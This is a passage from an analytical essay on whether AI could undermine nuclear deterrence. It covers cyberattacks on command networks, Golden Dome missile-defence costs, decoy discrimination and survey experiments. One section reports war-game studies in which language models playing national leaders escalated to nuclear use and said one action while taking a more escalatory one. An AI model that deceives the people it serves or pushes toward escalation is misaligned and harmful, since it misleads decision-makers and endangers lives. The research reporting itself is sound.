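Backup channels make the attacker's task much harder. Suppose an order can travel by five channels and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. If all five ran the same software, one flaw might disable them together, and the chance could rise to 90 per cent. It therefore matters that states use different software on different networks.

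Britain has a procedure for the loss of its whole government. Each missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. A commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens the letter, which may order retaliation. An attacker that destroyed London and every British transmitter could therefore still face retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose.

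American planners follow what Hays calls the "always/never rule", which requires that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and that nobody can ever use them otherwise. Letting crews act after they lose contact makes retaliation more certain but weakens central control. A submarine commander who hears nothing from home also has to work out whether the country has been destroyed or a cyberattack has only silenced its transmitters.

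Cutting communications may be more useful for delaying retaliation than for preventing it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay published online, argues that an attack on the command network might suppress decisions for minutes or hours, which the attacker could use to hunt for the remaining weapons. That would help against launchers still in their garrisons, but much less against submarines. In the earlier example of ten attack submarines searching Chinese or Russian patrol areas, a delay of 16 hours, as long as Iran's in 2025, would give them only about a 1 per cent chance of finding each missile submarine, so they would have to be following their targets already.

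### What AI hacking could add

AI models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws during 2026. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command network, and the hardest to assess. An intruder might blind the warning sensors or disrupt the transmission of orders. The worry is older than modern AI. Hays recounts that President Ronald Reagan questioned advisers about the computer security of American nuclear systems after watching the film *WarGames*.

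The United States is replacing old analogue equipment in its network with digital systems. Hays expects this to make the network faster and more resilient but also to create new vulnerabilities to hacking and jamming, including through suppliers. The network's boundary is also unclear. Shanahan points out that a "staggering number" of conventional military systems feed into the nuclear ones or could connect to them, and that some other nuclear states separate the two even less. An intruder might therefore get in through a conventional system. A cyberattack on conventional forces might also accidentally disable part of a nuclear network, creating the risk of inadvertent escalation that Johnson describes.

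It is not publicly known whether AI can break into a nuclear command network. Its success against commercial software is only indirect evidence, because an attacker can often download such software and practise on it, while nuclear networks are secret and some still use equipment that is hard to reach from outside. Winter-Levy thinks exploitable flaws almost certainly exist. The lack of public cases proves little, because a government that had found a flaw would hide it, and one that had caught an intruder might keep that secret too.

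AI also helps the defender, which can use it to find and repair flaws in its own code. The defender has the advantage of knowing how its network works, but it must test repairs to nuclear systems carefully, because a faulty update could itself block an order.

### Why hidden access might fail on the day

An attacker would probably have to break into a network long before the attack and maintain access in order to disable it at the right moment. Winter-Levy notes that the risk of discovery grows each day the attacker remains inside, and that a state that found foreign malware in its nuclear network might expect an attack and raise its alert level.

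The attacker could not test the malware on the real network, because the test might look like the beginning of a first strike. It would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. The defender might also replace a computer or change a procedure without the attacker noticing. A defender that found the malware could make it harmless but leave it in place, so that the attacker would go on believing it worked.

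Suppose the attacker has to disable six networks at once and has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling all six is 53 per cent. By the break-even formula, the prize would have to be worth about 0.88 times the damage from retaliation. If AI raised the chance for each network to 97 per cent, the chance of disabling all six would rise to 83 per cent and the required prize would fall to 0.2 times the damage. An attacker that had never tried the malware on its target would have little basis for choosing between these estimates.

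The defender has the same problem, because it cannot prove that its network is free of intruders. Fear of hidden access could lead it to give local commanders authority to fire, even if no rival had broken in.

### Golden Dome's design, cost and schedule

Missile defence can protect a command network from a first strike as well as stop missiles fired in retaliation. The United States defends its mainland against intercontinental missiles with one system, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has interceptors in Alaska and California. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from every kind of adversary, including Russia and China.

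The current plan is narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would prioritise "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation means a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The Pentagon wants to connect existing defences by 2028 and add newer technology, such as lasers and better sensors, by 2035. An official told DefenseScoop that the first working capability is due in summer 2028 (*CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

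The most ambitious part of Golden Dome would be space-based interceptors, satellites that fire a small rocket to collide with a missile. By August 2026, 12 contractors had passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. But Guetlein told Congress in April that the interceptors might be too expensive even for Golden Dome, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026).

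Guetlein puts the cost of the programme at $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that a defence matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods, and the budget office priced a design of its own because the Pentagon had not released one.

Most of the larger figure, $743 billion, comes from the interceptors in space. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* explains the calculation. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. The budget office therefore assumed 7,800 satellites, to have enough in range to engage ten missiles launched together. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere would bring each one down after about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 over two decades. Defense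 One (2026) reports a higher estimate from the budget analyst Todd Harrison, about $1 trillion for enough interceptors to stop five missiles.

Cheaper satellites would lower the cost of the layer much more than cheaper rockets would, because launches account for less than 5 per cent of it. If AI helped factories cut the average price of a satellite from $22 million to a tenth of that, the layer would cost roughly $120 billion, but it could still engage only ten missiles at once.

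Congress doesn't know exactly what it is funding in Golden Dome. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the budget office received its first briefing from the programme five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September. At the hearing, Senator Angus King said that nationwide coverage looked "not in the cards". In November, Senate appropriators proposed requiring an independent cost estimate. Russian and Chinese planners have even less information, and they may prefer to prepare for the system in Trump's order than for the smaller one that Guetlein describes.

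### What AI can and cannot improve

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes three phases of flight in which a defence can try to hit an intercontinental missile. The boost phase, when the engines burn brightly, lasts three to five minutes on current missiles. In midcourse, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute, so terminal interceptors have to be based very close to whatever they protect.

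Hitting a missile in the boost phase avoids decoys, because the missile has not released them yet, but leaves little time. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, points out that Russian and American solid-fuel missiles burn out in about three minutes, and that designers could build missiles that burn out in less than one. Several missiles launched together from one region could also overwhelm the few interceptors within reach.

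AI could save some time by confirming the launch and choosing an interceptor faster. Suppose a defence needs 60 seconds for these steps, which leaves the interceptor 120 seconds to fly during a three-minute boost phase. If AI cut the delay to 40 seconds, the interceptor would have 140 seconds. The area it can reach grows roughly with the square of its flight time, so the defence would need about 27 per cent fewer satellites, or about 5,700 instead of 7,800. But if the missile burned out in 60 seconds, the same 40-second delay would leave the interceptor only 20 seconds, and the defence would need about 49 times as many satellites as against the three-minute missile.

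Better software does not make the interceptor lighter either. Wright examined Brilliant Swarms, a proposal by the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton for 1,000 to 2,000 coordinated satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each. The part that steers into the missile would weigh about 30 kilograms before fuel, because it needs thrusters that can keep it on course towards an accelerating target. The satellite would also need a rocket powerful enough to push it out of orbit quickly. Wright concluded that satellites this light could not do what the company promised.

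In midcourse the defence has more time, but it has to tell warheads from decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Software can look for small differences in heat, radar reflection or movement. Suppose 20 warheads arrive with nine decoys each, making 200 objects. A program that recognised 95 per cent of the warheads and mistook 10 per cent of the decoys for warheads would select 19 warheads and 18 decoys. The defence could then fire at 37 objects instead of 200.

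That would be a large gain. The budget office's design includes 180 long-range interceptors on the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. That is too few to fire one at each of 200 objects, but enough to fire almost five at each of 37. The program would still mistake one real warhead for a decoy on average, and extra interceptors would not help stop that warhead.

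Reaching 95 per cent would also be difficult because developers have few recordings of an enemy's decoys. Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide their best decoys and perhaps to alter their missile tests so that American software is trained on misleading data. Wright says decoys in midcourse remain an unsolved problem after decades of work. The American Physical Society found that no missile defence had been shown to work against realistic intercontinental threats, and expected American capabilities to stay low for 15 years, even against North Korea. Its study predates the AI progress of 2026, and this weakens its forecast more for software than for rockets and satellites.

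### Stopping 20 surviving warheads

If a first strike leaves 20 warheads and the defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, four get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 is about 1 per cent. At 95 per cent, one gets through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 is 36 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one warhead gets through.

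For comparison, Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops about 80 to 90 per cent of its targets, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*, but those targets are short-range rockets, which are far slower. Two independent shots at each warhead, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would stop 96 per cent of warheads and raise the chance of stopping all 20 warheads to 44 per cent. If a decoy drew both shots, the second would add nothing.

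A defence is much more effective after a first strike has destroyed most of the missiles. The table shows the chance that no warhead arrives in the earlier example of 66 launchers, assuming each carries one warhead.

| | No defence | Defence stops 80% | Defence stops 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first strike | None | Less than one in a million | 3.4% |
| First strike destroys each launcher with 95% probability | 3.4% | 51.5% | 84.8% |

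Neither the strike on its own nor a defence at 80 per cent on its own would come close to protecting the attacker. Together they would protect it about half the time, and the break-even prize would fall from 28 times the damage from retaliation to 0.94 times. The strike also leaves the defence with more interceptors for each remaining warhead. A defence with 180 interceptors could not fire one at each of 600 warheads, but it could fire nine at each of 20.

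The effect on a leader in a crisis is similar. Suppose being struck first is worth −100, and striking first is worth −60 because the other side retaliates. The critical risk, above which striking first is better than waiting, is then 60 per cent. A defence that can handle only a small attack might raise the value of striking first to −30 but the value of being struck first only to −95. The critical risk would then fall to about 32 per cent.

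One surviving submarine could change all of these figures. If it fired 200 warheads, a defence that intercepted 95 per cent of them would let ten through on average.

Guetlein argues that Golden Dome strengthens deterrence by making an attacker doubt that an attack could succeed. An analysis from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues for a narrower defence that would protect nuclear forces, leaders and command systems without significantly protecting the population. Such a defence would help the United States retaliate, but rivals could still retaliate against American cities. It could therefore alarm Russia and China less than a shield over the whole country would. They would still have to trust the United States not to expand it. Interceptors in space also could not guard only a few sites, because they attack missiles near the launch site.

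### How Russia and China can respond

The simplest response is to build more warheads. If a state wants five to arrive on average, 25 must survive a first strike when the defence stops 80 per cent, and 100 when it stops 95 per cent. The Congressional Budget Office judged that Russia and China could overwhelm the hypothetical defence it assessed with the forces they already have, but might add missiles anyway to make sure they still could. Their planners also have to consider how much would survive an American first strike, which could be far less than they have now.

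Countries facing missile defences can also make each missile harder to stop. Wright reports that Russia's new Yars-M gives each warhead its own small engine, so the missile can release them all quickly instead of one at a time. Cheap rockets without warheads could draw fire from satellite-based interceptors. Russia or China could also use short-range missiles to destroy some of these satellites before launching their intercontinental missiles. But in a crisis, the United States might see an attack on its satellites as the start of a nuclear war.

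Other weapons avoid parts of the defence altogether. Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, lists several:

- Russia's Avangard, a glider that rides on an intercontinental missile and then manoeuvres at high speed. Interceptors in space could still attack the missile while its engines burn.
- Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which would fly through the atmosphere and not through space.
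- A Chinese system that sends a warhead part of the way round the Earth in orbit, so that it can approach from an unexpected direction.

Russia's Poseidon would travel underwater, where no missile interceptor could reach it. None of these weapons requires AI as advanced as the defender's.

For now, a rival can also add warheads or decoys for less than the United States spends on stopping them. Guetlein told senators that firing a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons was "an economically untenable proposition in the long term", though he hopes newer technology will make interceptors cheaper than the weapons they stop. A rival also has time to build more weapons, since Golden Dome is not due to be complete until 2035 and China more than doubled its arsenal in the seven years after 2019.

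The American Physical Society points out that a defence against nuclear missiles protects a country decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. Fear of earlier American missile defences has helped drive China's build-up. If Congress cancelled Golden Dome, Russia and China would probably keep the weapons they had built to defeat it.

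## Experiments on confidence and escalation in nuclear crises

Better sensors, hacking and missile defences would tempt a leader to strike first only if the leader trusted them, and James Johnson's argument depends on AI creating that trust. Researchers cannot run experiments on leaders in a real nuclear crisis, so they have used simulations and surveys to study parts of the question.

Researchers have measured what AI models choose when playing a national leader, how people judge a nuclear threat that a machine would carry out, and how readily people follow advice from AI. Results on one of these questions are weak evidence about the others. A model that recommends a nuclear strike is dangerous mainly if officials act on its advice, and people who accept AI's help in identifying an aircraft might still refuse its help in starting a war.

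### AI models as leaders in 21 crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

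On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both models moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one and told only the model whose action had been changed.

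Every game included nuclear threats. In 95 per cent of games, at least one model reached limited nuclear use or a higher step on the ladder, and in 76 per cent at least one reached the step of threatening cities. The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the steps above limited use are only threats.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
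|---|---|---|---|
| Reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, only through simulated accidents |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Nuclear threats seldom worked. After one model took a nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

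Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two conditions. Without a deadline, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond in every game and won three-quarters of them.

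Payne attributes the change to time pressure, but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, such as a plot to overthrow the government. The game's rules are another possible explanation. The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and the game ends at the deadline, so a model that attacks on the last turn can win before its victim retaliates. Two games ended with a nuclear strike exactly at the deadline. The last turn in effect removed the victim's second-strike capability, whereas a real leader who attacked at a deadline would still face retaliation the next day.

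The games also suggest how a good forecaster could create the overconfidence about predicting escalation that Johnson fears. In 66 per cent of cases, Claude forecast its rival's next action to within 50 points on a ladder scored up to 1,000, but in 6 per cent its forecast was at least 200 points too low. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. An AI adviser could build a good record early in a crisis, while the rival was holding back, and then misjudge the rival once it became desperate.

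Earlier models also escalated, but with less apparent purpose. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries in war games. The models escalated suddenly, with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues ran a game about a US-China conflict and found that models could be more aggressive than human experts and that their choices shifted with the wording of the scenario.

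The models in Payne's games tracked their rivals' records and used deception. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The set-up may explain part of the difference from the 2024 games, since each model had to forecast its rival's move and could announce one action but take another.

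### Single decisions, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead of whole crises. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

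In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent of its answers.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because they are per decision rather than per game. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules and the severity of the crises.

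The advice in the benchmark was also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A model that gave its preferred answer 85 per cent of the time would be about as consistent. An official who asked only once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might be a reasonable response to the country's position or a stereotype learned in training, and the experiment does not show which. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers told them that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Because the two statements always appeared together, either one could have caused the increase.

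Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact percentages are dated. The models' sensitivity to wording and circumstances also appears in the 2024 games and may persist in newer models.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

A nuclear threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would bring retaliation. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) reasoned that automation could make such a threat more credible because fear would not stop a computer from carrying it out. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken can force the other to swerve by throwing away the steering wheel.

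Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO attack, and Western intelligence confirms that Russia has switched it on.

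In the first two experiments, participants from the public each received one version. The second experiment used milder wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. In the third, 117 members of parliament (MPs) received both versions because the sample was too small to divide. The table shows the effect of automation.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
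|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference, about 39% either way |
| Support for NATO attacking anyway | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The MPs did not think the automated threat was more likely to be carried out, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when facing a computer they could not bargain with, or may have thought they could more easily justify backing down by citing an unprecedented machine. The experiment did not test either explanation.

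*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for policymakers, says that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The first experiment fits both claims, but each of the other two supports only one. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that states may be tempted to automate for this reason, which is plausible, though the MPs' answers make the likely gain look smaller.

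These experiments show how a state might use automation to coerce another, not whether AI makes a first strike attractive. Respondents could support or oppose a conventional attack on Russian forces in Estonia, but the survey did not offer them an attack on Russia's nuclear weapons. That option could matter because people who think a rival's machine may fire by mistake see a greater chance of being hit, which in Ellsberg's model strengthens the case for striking first. An automated threat meant to make an enemy back down could therefore also give that enemy a reason to strike first.

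### How far people follow AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, rely on AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

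Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern. They argue that beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

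Describing the algorithm as well tested made people only about two percentage points more likely to change their answers. The description had more effect on people who already trusted AI and little effect on those who distrusted it. Less skilled participants were also more likely to change their answers. When AI advised them, people who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who got every round right.

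Changing an answer is not always a mistake, however. In five practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are almost guessing have good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system. Half of the advice was wrong, but participants had no way to know this. The experiment therefore measures reliance on AI better than it measures excessive reliance.

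A president looking at a map of supposed launcher positions would be much like the participants who did badly in the practice rounds, because presidents cannot interpret radar images themselves and have to rely on someone or something else. However, wrongly identifying an aircraft in a survey has no consequences, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

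There is less evidence on professionals, and it is mixed. The Patriot crews that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 relied too heavily on their system. But Horowitz describes a survey in which soldiers who call in air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when their capabilities were identical. A meta-analysis of 162 pairs of experiments, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, found that elites usually respond to experimental changes much as the public does. The MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study were a partial exception, so it is risky to assume that a president would respond like the average survey participant.

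### A system that claims to have found every weapon

Horowitz explains this conflicting evidence by arguing that trust in a technology changes over time. At first, people expect more from the technology than it can deliver, and users are prone to automation bias. Disappointment or accidents then produce a "trust gap", in which people trust the technology too little even as it improves. During the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders that were already effective. With more knowledge and experience, people eventually judge the technology accurately, which Horowitz calls calibration.

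Horowitz offers this as a conceptual model and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, gained acceptance steadily without excessive enthusiasm. The aircraft experiment supports the model only indirectly, because it compared people with different amounts of knowledge at one moment and did not follow anyone as they learned.

Suppose a new AI system appears to have located all 66 launchers in the earlier example and estimates that an attack would have a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. In the period of overtrust, a leader may accept this estimate without question. If the true figure is 95 per cent, that small error makes the chance of destroying all 66 appear to be 94 per cent when it is 3.4 per cent. Horowitz considers this period the most dangerous for strategic stability, partly because armed forces may take more risks in a crisis if they believe AI gives them an advantage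 in surveillance.

If the system fails publicly, perhaps by sending aircraft to bomb empty garages in a conventional war, its owners may distrust even a much better version. For a first strike, this undertrust is probably good, because leaders would turn down an attack that might have worked. In a warning system it could be dangerous, because officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz also thinks a little distrust could be useful when a system reports incoming missiles, as Petrov's distrust was in 1983.

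The attacker's commanders may lose faith in the system after using it, while the rival, which knows it mainly from speeches and budgets, still believes it works. The rival could then put warheads on its missiles or adopt launch on warning in response to a threat the attacker no longer believes in.

Commanders may never learn how far to trust a claim that an AI system has found every weapon. Analysts can check a reported launcher by taking a sharper picture of it, but they cannot check one that the system missed. If 990 of 1,000 reports are correct, commanders will reasonably trust the next one. They may then also trust the claim that the system missed nothing, even though none of those checks tested it.

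Comparing two independent search methods would help a little. Suppose one method finds 60 launchers, another finds 50, and 45 appear on both lists. The standard estimate of the total is 60 × 50 / 45, or about 67. The two lists together contain 65 launchers, which suggests about two are missing. But if ten more launchers are in tunnels that neither method can search, the lists and the estimate will be the same.

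### An experiment on targeting and first strikes

None of these experiments tests whether better targeting information makes leaders more willing to strike first, because none of them varies the quality of that information. Payne came closest in one crisis, warning the models of an imminent attack and telling them that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Gemini chose all-out nuclear war within four turns. But no model played the same crisis with worse odds for a first strike, so the effect of that sentence is unknown.

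A direct test would present military officers and officials with a hypothetical crisis in which intelligence puts the chance of an enemy nuclear attack at 20 per cent. Each participant would see one estimate of the chance that a first strike would destroy every enemy weapon, either 3, 50 or 94 per cent. Half would be told that this estimate came from an AI system, and the other half that it came from human analysts with the same record. Participants would then choose between waiting, raising the alert level, launching a conventional attack on the launchers and launching a nuclear attack.

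Participants would also estimate the chance that no weapon survives, which would show whether they believed what they had read. They would also give the lowest chance of complete success at which they would recommend attacking. Comparing the two answers would help separate a leader who has come to believe the odds are better from one who has become willing to accept worse odds. The briefing could include an optional file on an exercise in which the same method missed several launchers. If fewer people opened the file when the estimate came from AI, that would be direct evidence of automation bias.

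| Result | Meaning for Johnson's argument |
|---|---|
| More people attack as the odds improve, whatever the source | Better targeting is tempting, and AI matters only if it improves the targeting |
| More people attack when AI reports the same odds | Trust in AI adds a danger of its own |
| Fewer people attack when AI reports the same odds | Distrust of AI offsets part of its effect on targeting |
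| Almost nobody attacks, even at 94 per cent | The step about confidence is probably wrong for nuclear strikes |

Finding enough participants would be the main difficulty. If 10 per cent of people recommended an attack when analysts supplied the estimate and 20 per cent did when AI supplied it, an experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 117 people split into two groups, it could reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 10 against 30 per cent. Recruiting officials is possible, though. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles, which tested whether public opinion affects their views on using nuclear weapons. Researchers could run the test on AI models first by changing one sentence in Payne's published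 program, but the results would show only what the models might advise.

A second version of the experiment would put participants on the weaker side. They would learn that a rival had acquired the targeting system, then choose among waiting, dispersing their launchers, adopting launch on warning, and using nuclear weapons first. If Johnson is right, news of the system would move both sides closer to nuclear use. If only the weaker side moved closer, the danger would come from fear of AI rather than confidence in it.

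## Whether a sudden lead in AI could make a first strike feasible

After American hydrophones exposed its submarines in the Cold War, the Soviet Navy had about two decades to recover. Some writers accept that deterrence can survive progress at that pace, but expect it to fail if one state gains a large lead in AI within months or a few years. They usually mean a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task, or in superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

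### How a lead in research could become a lead in weapons

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived partly through luck but mostly because missiles improved too gradually for one state to disarm another. If the United States had acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, the essay suggests that American leaders would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more varied, and Soviet leaders to attack first. A state that automated its military research with superintelligent AI might gain a similar lead.

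Pimpale's scenario does not require superintelligence. In the longer study, Pimpale assumes that by the mid-2030s AI does most programming and almost all routine office work, while people run the experiments. Pimpale expects AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. This forecast may be too cautious, because the best models already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The scenario also requires AI to design hardware, which Pimpale calls more speculative.

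The main effect would be on cost. Planners use the cost-exchange ratio to compare the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses money on every exchange. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without comparable AI still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. Nine cheap, convincing decoys per missile would cancel that advantage unless the interceptor hit the missile before it released them.

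Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to examine whether AI could cut costs tenfold. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI did all of this work for free, costs would still be between a third and a half of the original. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

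Pimpale thinks this is plausible because suppliers' prices cover design and testing as well as parts. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But AI would lower these prices only if it spread through the whole supply chain, including small firms that make a few devices a year.

### Six conditions for a disarming strike

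Pimpale lists six conditions that an attacker would have to meet at the same time. In Pimpale's view, all six are physically possible, so it is the cost of meeting them that has protected deterrence so far.

| Condition | How a large AI lead might help, according to Pimpale |
|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Missiles fired from nearby submarines arrive within about ten minutes, and hacking confuses or delays the warning |
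| Find and destroy every missile submarine | Radar and laser satellites detect submarines, and underwater drones follow them |
| Find and destroy every mobile launcher | The same radar satellites locate launchers |
| Destroy every silo | Missiles become faster and more accurate |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors wait in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons | Accurate low-yield warheads kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

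Two of these solutions conflict. A small warhead can destroy a silo if it lands within a few metres, but it is poorly suited to attacking a truck whose position is uncertain. A 1-kiloton warhead would destroy launchers only within about 0.6 kilometres, compared with Li's figure of about 2.9 kilometres for a 100-kiloton warhead. An attacker that needed 19 of the larger warheads to destroy one moving launcher would need about 410 of the smaller ones.

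A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid this problem if the launchers were all in their garrisons, as Pimpale's longer study assumes. The attacker would then have to search for only a handful of submarines at sea. The victim would also have less time. With the warning and launch times assumed earlier for China, a ten-minute flight would leave its leaders one minute to decide.

A peacetime strike needs the strongest motive, however, because the attacker is not trying to escape a war it thinks is coming. A state whose lead is growing also gains by waiting, since its odds of success improve and its rival may concede without a fight. A leading state is more tempted to strike if it expects to lose its advantage soon, perhaps because its rival is about to build a similar AI system.

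### How slowly nuclear forces change

Three researchers associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, worry about the United States as the victim. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes defence planning as keeping two clocks together, one for how fast a country develops its weapons and one for how fast science gives adversaries new ways to defeat them. Shipbuilders began the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and are due to finish it in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

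AI has already made some research much faster than anyone could have forecast from earlier trends. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would not have matched AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, until the 2070s. Generous and colleagues expect similar jumps on problems where answers are easy to check, such as finding new ways to identify underwater vehicles, because AI can make thousands of attempts.

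That example is worrying because navies already hold years of recordings that AI could use to test ideas. If the recordings contain a signal that nobody has noticed, AI might find it in weeks. China would gain more from such a discovery than the United States would, because the United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads on submarines.

Pimpale's longer study estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could become able to disarm a rival in two to five years. If the rival responded by ordering a submarine like the Columbia, it would arrive six to nine years too late. But many responses are faster. China built about 320 silos in two to three years, and a navy can send another existing boat to sea within weeks or months. Slow construction would also delay the attacker if it needed more submarines to fire from close range.

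Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing weapons could fix every weakness AI might find. They favour preparing many different kinds of weapon, including designs the United States developed but never deployed, so that one discovery could not defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

### Why deterrence might survive a large lead

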